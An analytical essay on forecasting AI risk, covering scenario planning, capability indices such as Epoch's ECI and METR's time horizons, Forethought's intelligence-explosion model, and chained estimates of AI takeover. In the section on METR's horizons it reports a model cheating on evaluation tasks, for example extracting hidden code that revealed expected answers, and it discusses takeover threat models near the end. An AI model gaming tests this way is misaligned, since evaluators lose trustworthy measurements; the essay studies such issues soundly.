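Even if forecasters agreed on a probability, a government couldn't decide what to do from it, because it has to judge a law by how much the law changes the risk. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay notes that climate scientists can compare a policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, since companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Two forecasters who both say 5% might be assuming very different amounts of safety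 work.

### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning tries to avoid the need for a single forecast. Planners describe several plausible futures, work out how each policy would perform in each, and look for policies that do tolerably well in all of them. Convergence Analysis recommends this for AI governance as a complement to forecasting. Its simple example combines three timelines for human-level AI (in about 5 years, in about 20 years, or not in the foreseeable future) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. This gives nine scenarios, few enough to consider one by one.

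The number of scenarios grows quickly with the number of factors. One study of EU competition law used five factors, which gave 486 combinations, so it considered each factor separately. That can be misleading, because early arrival might be good if AI is easy to make safe and terrible if it isn't. Another study used 14 factors, which gave more than 15 million combinations. It surveyed experts on what they expected and used a computer to reduce the answers to four scenarios, so it relied on expert forecasts before comparing any policies.

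Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. They think many of the necessary policies would help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. Whether other policies help or do harm depends on how AI develops. Encouraging companies to release open models, which anyone can download, would spread power more widely if AI develops like earlier technologies, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

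An example with invented scores shows how a planner might choose:

| Policy | AI develops like earlier technologies | AI becomes superintelligent and hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage open models | +10 | −50 |
| Restrict powerful AI to a few developers | −10 | +20 |
| Build defences and require incident reports | +4 | +5 |

The third policy is never the best, but it is the only one that does no harm in either future. A planner can choose it without assigning probabilities to the two futures.

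Let p be the probability of the second future. The average scores are 10 − 60p for open models, −10 + 30p for restrictions and 4 + p for defences. Defences have the highest average when p is between about 10% and 48%. This is the kind of answer Hickman was asking for, and it supports scenario planning, because a planner who can't decide whether p is 15% or 40% should choose defences either way. But a planner who is confident that p is 2% should prefer open models, and one who is confident that it is 70% should prefer restrictions.

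Planners also rely on probabilities when they decide which futures to include. Suppose they add one in which a dangerous system arrives before the defences are ready, where defences score −30, restrictions 0 and open models −60. The worst result for defences is now −30, while the worst for restrictions is still −10. A planner who picks the policy with the least bad worst result would switch to restrictions, even if the new future had a one-in-a-billion chance. To leave that future out, the planner has to judge that it is too unlikely to matter. Convergence Analysis accepts that if no strategy works in every scenario, planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

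Narayanan and Kapoor face the same choice over open models. They recommend that governments cautiously encourage these models for now and be ready to change course. This makes sense if superintelligence is unlikely or would come with plenty of warning. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes both their general picture and their expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly. Being ready to change course also helps less here than with most policies, because a government can stop future releases but can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

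## Can capability be measured on one scale?

A government that plans to change course if AI becomes more dangerous needs to know how capable AI is. Ranking today's models is fairly easy, but measuring how far apart they are is much harder. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 40, 50 and 60 on some scale. Anyone who concludes that progress was steady is assuming that both ten-point steps were equally large improvements in what matters, such as the ability to break into computers. Setting a danger threshold at 90 also requires knowing what another three ten-point steps would add.

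On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps always represent equal amounts. People who extend capability trends often write as if capability scores formed an interval scale, but their critics doubt this. If the scores only rank models, a growth rate calculated from them depends as much on the choice of scale as on progress in AI.

### How Epoch calculates its index

No single benchmark can track AI for long, because recent models score close to 100% on the old ones and old models would score close to zero on the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, present the method behind the ECI, which joins many benchmarks together. They assume that

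score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Statisticians call it a link function because it links capability, which they can't observe, to the score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope α sets how quickly the score rises around that point.

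A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They included no dates or training computation figures, so they did not assume the roughly steady rise they found in the leading models' capability.

The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every C and every D would not change any predicted score. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

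Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Ten more points multiply its odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. If every benchmark had the same slope, a point would multiply the odds by the same factor on all of them, which would make it a true unit, at least for the skill of answering benchmark questions.

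### How the choice of curve sets the gaps

Suppose one model scores 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and another scores 27%. By the formula, the first model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is 1 unit below it, a gap of 3 units. But the data are only the two percentages, and a different S-shaped curve would give a different gap. To make the curves comparable, the table defines one unit on each curve as the distance from 27% to 50%.

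| Link function | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Epoch's choice) | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Normal (from the bell curve) | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Complementary log-log (lopsided) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Cauchy (approaches 0% and 100% slowly) | 1 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

All four curves keep the models in the same order. They differ modestly for mid-range scores and more near the top. A model that scored 99% would be 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty on the logistic curve and 36 units above it on the Cauchy curve.

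Where many benchmarks overlap, researchers can check which curve fits best, though several may fit about equally well. They also have to assume that one shape suits every benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%. They think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero, where the curve is almost flat. A forecaster who used one of those benchmarks as a danger threshold would therefore tend to place the threshold too far away.

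The choice of benchmarks affects the scale too. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index, even though the questions would be the same. Critics add that designers write new benchmarks to separate the leading models of the day. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test reasoning, mathematics and coding, which the new reasoning models do best. This change in the tests could explain some of the ECI's speed-up in 2024. METR's suite also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the leading models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at around the same time. The two measures may therefore both show a speed-up in 2024 partly because they have similar flaws.

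### The same progress on two charts

In the same notation as the ECI, the curve that METR fits to each model's results is

p = σ(b(ln h − ln t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. This is Epoch's formula with ln h as the capability, ln t as the difficulty and b as the slope. Epoch works out difficulty from the AI models' own scores, whereas METR measures it on people and takes a geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. METR also reports h itself instead of its logarithm.

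In 2026 critics argued that the time horizon is roughly an exponential transformation of a total score. In a hypothetical suite, six tasks take a person 1 minute, six take 2 minutes, six take 4 minutes, and so on. A model that solves only the 60 shortest tasks can handle tasks of up to 512 minutes. If the next version solves the next six, its limit is 1,024 minutes. Six more tasks always double the limit, whether from one minute to two or from 8.5 hours to 17. The number of tasks solved could therefore rise steadily while the limit grew exponentially. On METR's real tasks, the critics found that each doubling of the horizon went with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the total score.

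The ECI and the time horizon have a similar relationship. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes was roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), on their original scale, where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Equal steps between those two scores give:

| Capability score (C) | Time horizon | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 (GPT-4) | 4 minutes | |
| 1.95 | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
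| 2.30 | 50 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 2.65 (GPT-5) | 181 minutes | 131 minutes |

Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028. Their forecast can be expressed in either of two units, as three more improvements the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 or as a time horizon of 17 weeks. Most people would probably find the time horizon more alarming, although the forecast is the same.

In METR's defence, it measured the human times separately, and AI success might have turned out to be barely related to their logarithm. The critics reply that the exponential comes from people, because the time someone needs grows enormously as a task gets harder for them. An adult can recall 7 × 8 in a second, while a child who hasn't learned it may need a minute. An exam question that takes a mathematics student an hour might take most other adults months of study, but few people would call the student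 a thousand times more capable.

Treating the horizon as an amount of capability also leads to a strange conclusion. According to Lee, the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If capability were proportional to the horizon, those two months would have added as much capability as the entire previous history of AI.

The critics are probably right that exponential growth in the time horizon doesn't show that capability in general is growing exponentially. But hours have a practical meaning that ECI points lack. An employer pays for hours of work, and someone planning a cyberattack may need to know whether AI can do a month of the work involved.

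Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated how difficulty for AI depends on human time. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost in line with the logarithm of time. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian's horizon estimates also performed better than METR's on data left out of the fit.

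Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024). Models crossed most of the easy stretch between those dates. If Fithian is right, that tenfold rise took less improvement than the next one would, and a forecaster who treats all doublings as equal is mixing easy ones with hard ones.

### Does one number describe a model?

A single score makes sense only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others, which is mostly the case. The formula that Ho and colleagues use gives each model only one capability number, yet it accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Their capability score also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which they did not use to calculate it. Individual benchmark scores account for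 less of that variation, with a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare.

Some of this agreement could arise because newer models are better at almost everything, so two scores can rise together even if the skills they measure are barely related. Comparing models of the same age would be a stricter test of a common factor.

The formula's errors also show that models specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is general capability, and the other, which he calls "Claudiness", is being good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

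This second factor could matter for risk. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its own field. A model that was superb at hacking but mediocre at everything else might never reach a danger threshold defined by the ECI.

Length alone doesn't determine how hard a task is for AI either. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, found that the prediction errors of METR's curve formed blocks, with groups of models deviating from the curve in similar ways.

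Ududec, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, tried treating each task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In the simplest version, a model that gets 1% of steps wrong has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. A model that gets 0.5% wrong has the same chance of finishing a 138-step task. Halving the error rate also doubles the number of steps that a model can finish 80% of the time, from about 22 to 44. This could explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons grow at almost the same rate, which puzzled Ududec. His full model removed the blocks among AI models but left a similar pattern among tasks, so tasks probably differ in some way that neither approach captures.

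### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR has also estimated horizons outside its usual software tasks and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in another field is 100 times shorter than in software and both double every four months, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years. A forecaster who used the software trend to predict a biological danger could be wrong by that much even with the right growth rate.

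A computer can mark METR's standard tasks, and agents do worse on messier work. Their performance drops substantially when METR judges the whole result instead of using automatic tests. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments for METR's November update, according to Newsroom America. In that update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

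Success also varies a lot within a single job, so one horizon for "AI research" would hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between METR's horizon and the horizon for real work is growing. He finds that the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. If the horizon for real work were always a fixed fraction of METR's, forecasters could account for the gap by adding a fixed delay.

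OpenAI's figures for a longer period look less discouraging. From March to October, its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, a 3.6-fold increase in the odds of success. If METR's formula applies with b = 1, the horizon also rose 3.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every four months. This check is rough because nobody has measured b for OpenAI's work, but it suggests that ability at real research can improve at a rate similar to the one METR measured, while starting from a much lower level.

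### When the horizon depends on who marks the test

METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June failed to produce a usable number. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
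|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The order of the models was also in doubt, since an estimate of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below Claude Opus 4.6 and one of 270 hours would put it far above. METR considered none of the three figures robust. The capability measurement had come to depend on the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave.

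The suite also had too few long tasks. In January METR raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated. Having so few long tasks makes the results very uncertain. For example, if a model's horizon depends entirely on five 20-hour tasks, with b = 1, solving two of them gives a horizon of about 13 hours, while solving three gives 30 hours.

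The human completion times add more uncertainty to METR's time horizons. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, because METR's usual method averages only the times of successful attempts. Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

### Which forecasts need equal steps

Some judgements about risk need only a ranking of models by capability. METR couldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but it concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. A rule that requires extra safeguards for any model more capable than a named reference model also needs only a ranking.

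SaferAI's risk models also depend mainly on the order of capability levels. Its experts make a separate estimate for each level, so the levels don't have to be equally far apart. A higher level only has to help an attacker at least as much as a lower one.

To predict when AI will reach a threshold, a forecaster needs a scale on which growth has been regular and will stay regular. This takes more than an ordering, but it doesn't take a true interval scale. Suppose a threshold lies 1.1 units above GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' original scale. If capability rises by their estimate of 0.55 units a year, AI will reach the threshold in two years. In time horizons, the same threshold is 58 times GPT-5's horizon and growth is 7.6-fold a year, which also gives two years. But a forecaster who assumed that the horizon would keep rising by the same number of minutes each year would get about 65 years.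 Past data strongly favour the first two calculations over the third, but can't guarantee that growth will stay regular on either scale. The forecaster also needs some other evidence of what a system 1.1 units above GPT-5 could do.

Claims that progress is speeding up depend on a point representing the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose the scores rose by 10 points in one year and by 19 in the next. If a point higher on the scale represents only half as much improvement as a point lower down, the second year's progress was worth 9.5 of the earlier points, and there was no acceleration. The confidence interval accounts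 for noise in the scores, but not for the possibility that points represent different amounts of improvement.

METR has other evidence for the acceleration, but it also warns, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Noise can also make steady progress look like acceleration. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting a sudden acceleration gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

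The exponent r in the growth rule dA/dt = k · Aʳ also depends on what A measures. If A is the ECI and it rises at a constant rate, r is 0. If A is the time horizon, r is 1 for the same history. A forecaster who says progress is exponential or faster therefore has to say what A measures.

Forecasts that turn capability into an amount of harm also need a scale with equal steps, unless someone measures the harm at each level. For example, the regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose assumes that each extra point on a benchmark adds the same amount of uplift. Researchers can test this by running trials in which people use models at several levels of capability, and they can fit a curve if a straight line doesn't match the results. Critics of general scales would replace them with narrower measures in their own units, such as the number of AI-enabled cyberattacks or the price of insurance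 against them. These are easier to interpret, but attacks and insurance claims provide data only after people have started using the systems.

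## How cutoffs and priors shape the result

METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic raises the larger question of how fast progress would be if AI did all the research. No AI system has done that yet, so nobody can measure the answer. Forecasters build models instead, and they have to guess several of the coefficients.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) gives the range and shape of every prior it uses, so anyone can work out which guesses matter most.

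### A model of AI that does AI research

The model starts when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each as capable as the person but thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips, so all further progress must come from software, which here includes algorithms, training data and the tools around an AI model. Software "doubles" when the company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or makes an equally useful improvement. Better software provides more research labour, which improves the software further.

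Four numbers determine how this loop develops:

| Parameter | Lowest | Median | Highest | Spread evenly over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times | The logarithm |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | The logarithm |
| Ceiling on software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | The number itself |
| Penalty for parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | The logarithm |

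The returns to research, r, are measured as the number of times software doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. The penalty p accounts for researchers getting in each other's way and having to share the same chips. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2ᵖ, which is only 1.23 when p is 0.3. The ceiling is the point where software can't improve any further. As software approaches it, r falls steadily to zero.

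Forethought runs the model many times with different values from these ranges and reports the results in years of recent AI progress. About half of that progress came from software and half from more computation. With chips fixed, software has to supply all of the progress, so three years of AI progress takes six years' worth of software progress.

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
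|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year results to about 60% and 20%. It describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little faith in the exact numbers.

### What r and the ceiling each do

In an earlier Forethought study, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson explain the feedback loop with a small example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair will finish in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. If it takes six papers, they will need three months, so progress is slowing down.

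If research labour is simply proportional to the level of software, and there is no ceiling and no penalty for parallel work, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. With r = 0.7, each takes 35% more. (This r is not the exponent in the growth rule dA/dt = k · Aʳ. In this simple version, that exponent equals 2 − 1/r, so both numbers are 1 when growth is exponential.)

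Adding the penalty p changes the factor to 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The table gives the total time as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes, with r held constant:

| r | p | 20 doublings (a millionfold improvement) | 40 doublings (a trillionfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 (no penalty) | 8 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 1 (no penalty) | 1,100 | 420,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 15 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 53 | 370 |

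In the first row, after software has improved a millionfold, improving it another millionfold takes less time than the first doubling did. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 9.2 times as long as the first. The value of r therefore sets the speed, and when r is above 1, software improves so quickly that the size of the explosion depends almost entirely on the ceiling. In the second row, if the first doubling took a month, the twentieth would finish after about 90 years, so a ceiling at 20 doublings or beyond would make no difference before then.

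The penalty makes the contrast much weaker. Forethought's median first doubling takes about 11 days, because software has recently doubled every three months and the initial speed-up is eightfold. With r = 0.7 and p = 0.3, a millionfold improvement would take about 20 months, even though progress would slow throughout. An r below 1 rules out an ever-faster explosion but doesn't guarantee a slow or safe transition.

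### How much comes from the initial speed-up

The prior on the initial speed-up almost reproduces the one-year results without any feedback, although most discussion of the model concerns r. To fit three years of AI progress into one, software has to improve six times as fast as it has recently. If the initial speed-up is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 32, it exceeds 6 in 60% of cases. A model in which the pace stayed constant after the initial jump would therefore give 60%, compared with Forethought's 57%.

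| Result | Forethought's model | Initial speed-up only, with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years within one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years within one year | 18% | 17%, or 10% if the ceiling still applies |
| 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

This happens because feedback speeds up progress in some runs and slows it in others, and over a year these effects nearly cancel for the three-year result. Feedback matters much more for the four-month results, so a reader who thinks r is too high has most reason to doubt the most extreme outcomes. The evidence for the initial speed-up is more relevant to doubts about the 60% figure.

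That evidence is mostly expert opinion. Five AI researchers' answers imply a 10-fold speed-up when they were asked about the total effect, but a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic model gives 15-fold. It assumes that having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, and that thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. *AI 2027* estimates a 5-fold speed-up for a system that may be slightly weaker than the one in Forethought's model, and a 417-fold speed-up for a stronger one.

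Forethought chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have found the easiest improvements already. That is a sensible reason to choose a lower median, but it doesn't determine how much lower. If Forethought had centred an equally wide range on 15, the no-feedback estimate of the probability of three years of progress within one year would have been 83% instead of 60%.

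### Three ways to know nothing about r

Suppose a forecaster believes that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6 and has no idea where. The natural response is to treat all the values equally, but there are several ways to do this:

| Probability spread evenly over | Median r | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/r | 0.7 | 33% |
| The logarithm of r | 1.2 | 58% |
| r | 2.0 | 81% |

All three rows have the same limits. The first row uses 1/r, which is the number of times total research has to double for software to double once. Someone who thinks about how much work an improvement takes might spread probability evenly over 1/r, while someone who thinks about how much improvement the work produces might spread it evenly over r. Although both are equally ignorant, the first would think accelerating progress unlikely and the second would expect it.

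Forethought's choice, the logarithm, is probably the best of the three. Under it, twice the median and half the median are equally plausible, and the forecaster gets the same answer working with r or 1/r. But the result still depends on the limits of the range. Lowering the bottom from 0.4 to 0.2 would reduce the chance that r exceeds 1 from 58% to 44%, without any new evidence about AI.

Better data would make the choice of prior matter less. Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. If a forecaster could treat those figures as firm limits, the three priors would give probabilities of 70%, 80% and 88% that progress accelerates, so forecasters using any of them would expect acceleration.

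### From image recognition to r = 1.2

The difficulty is that Epoch's figure comes from people making image-recognition programs cheaper to train, and the forecast concerns AI systems improving AI in general. Forethought starts from Epoch's central estimate and adjusts it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training can also produce more capable AI | 2.8 |
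| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments will stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers will have no new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Improvements will be harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment has a reason, but several are large and rest on little data. The first doubles r because small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying it by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Without that adjustment, Forethought's final median would have been 0.6. Without the second it would have been 0.8, and without the fourth it would have been 2.1. The median was close to the value that separates acceleration from slowdown, and almost any change to the adjustments would have moved it to one side or the other.

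Estimates from other fields don't settle the question. Forethought's earlier study cites central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought considers all of these less relevant to advanced AI than image recognition.

The most serious objection to r = 1.2 concerns computing power. Researchers need to run experiments, and a company with a fixed number of chips can't run more of them just because it has more researchers. Critics estimate from AI companies' spending that computing power accounts for about two thirds of what goes into AI research, and labour for only a third. Forethought's median values imply that software would double 2.4 times if labour and computing power both doubled. Forethought attributes half of this to labour, which gives 1.2. If labour's share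 is only a third, r is 0.8, and progress slows down from the start.

The case for an explosion could be weaker still, because Forethought assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though less and less effectively. If no amount of labour can replace some experiments, fixed computing power will eventually limit progress, however high r is.

In reply, Forethought argues that the most informative experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. These runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies have not been able to do many more experiments of that size, and past progress may have depended less on additional computing power than it seems. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Both points are plausible, but neither shows that r is above 1. A company could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen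 research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. Until someone does this, much confidence on either side is hard to justify.

### Where the ceiling comes from

To estimate the ceiling on software improvement, Forethought first compares AI with human learning. Like Erdil, it estimates that a person's learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Training the first AI able to automate AI research might take about 10²⁸, so software could improve about ten-thousandfold before AI learned as efficiently as people do. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought puts this gap between a hundredfold and a millionfold.

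It then estimates how far AI could go beyond human learning:

| Source of improvement | Guess |
|---|---|
| More training data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Data of higher quality | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
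| A better learning algorithm than the one evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the lowest guesses gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the highest gives about fourteen. Fourteen seemed extremely high to Forethought, and some gains might have been counted twice, so it lowered the upper end to ten. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude for catching up with people gives a range of 6 to 16. At the recent rate of tenfold growth in effective compute per year, this equals 6 to 16 years of progress.

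This range determines some of the conclusions. Forethought says that AI progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year without a major paradigm shift. The range guarantees this result in the model, because no run allows more than 16 years of progress. It also rules out ten years of progress in the 40% of runs where the ceiling is below ten years. In the other 60%, the chance of ten years of progress within one year is 18/60, or 30%. A forecaster who was sure that the ceiling was at least ten years of progress away, but otherwise agreed with Forethought, would raise the published 18% to 30%.

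In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why Davidson guessed a 3- to 30-fold gain from better learning algorithms, when known physical limits would allow 300-fold or even 3-million-fold. Davidson agreed that this part was especially ungrounded. He said the ceiling was far more uncertain than his simulation assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more probable. He got many of the figures by asking knowledgeable people to guess.

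He also defended the estimate as better than nothing. Ten orders of magnitude would be a much bigger efficiency gain than any recorded in machine learning, and r might fall below 1 long before software had improved that much. These are good reasons to think an enormous explosion is less likely than a modest one, but they do little to justify a probability of zero beyond 16 years.

The ceiling also affects r. In its final adjustment, Forethought lowers its estimate of r from 1.7 to 1.2 by assuming that software is now about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and will use up three of them by 2030. If the limits were only five orders of magnitude away, the same calculation would reduce r to about 0.7.

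The second effect comes from the assumption that r falls by an equal amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. With an 11-year ceiling, progress therefore stops accelerating after less than two years' worth of improvement. Forethought admits that r could easily follow a different path, and that it might stay near its current level until software is within one order of magnitude of its limits. Acceleration would then last for about ten years' worth of improvement, with the same ceiling and initial r.

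Forethought tested two variations of the model. In one, developers have to spend some of their software improvements on shortening training runs, and the chance of ten years of progress within one year rose only from 17% to 19%. In the other, AI takes over research gradually. Because this version starts earlier, Forethought raised the ceiling to between 9 and 19 years and the median r to 1.7. The chance of ten years of progress within one year then rose from 17% to 32%, while the chance of three years rose only from 56% to 59%. Forethought thinks these higher values probably explain the change. If so, the ten-year result depends much more on the ceiling and r than the three-year result does.

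### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe usually requires more than a growth model. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to an AI takeover into six steps, including people building powerful AI, some of that AI seeking power in ways nobody intended, and humanity permanently losing control. He estimated the probability of each step assuming the previous ones had happened, then multiplied the probabilities. This gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%.

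The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that this kind of calculation hides something important. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a similar chain, which starts from the assumption that someone builds AGI:

| Step, given the ones before | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than attractive but unsafe AGI | 72.8% |
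| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets the opportunity to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. The third step excludes catastrophes that someone ordered, because the essay covers only AI that is out of control.

The author had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random, multiply those six answers rather than the averages, and repeat this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the results and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The distribution is lopsided because one very low answer makes the whole product small, and no high answer can make up for it, since multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged.

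The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results, an average taken on a logarithmic scale. This is probably the wrong average for deciding how much to worry. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then the ordinary average, about 25%, while the geometric mean is 2.2%. If the computer picks the answers independently, the ordinary average of the results is the product of the six averages, apart from chance variation and small adjustments to the data. The simulation therefore gives no reason to reduce the 18.7%.

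The essay is more convincing about the spread. If the world is probably either fairly safe or very dangerous, it is worth spending a lot of money to find out which, and a policy designed for a risk of 18.7% might suit neither case. Answers about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI best separated the two kinds of world, so the essay recommends more research on that question.

But the spread depends on whether the steps are independent. The essay describes its method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%.

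| | Steps vary independently | All steps are high or low together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.6% | 27% |
| Typical result | 0.07% (the median) | Either 53% or one in a million |
| Geometric mean | 0.07% | 0.07% |

If the steps vary independently, all six are high in only one case out of 64. The risk in that case is 53%, which contributes more than half of the 1.6% average. If they all move together, that case comes up half the time. The forecaster knows exactly as much about each individual step in both columns, but the overall risk differs by a factor of 17. The geometric mean is the same in both, so it gives no warning that anything has changed. (That the 1.6% in this example matches the essay's headline is a coincidence.)

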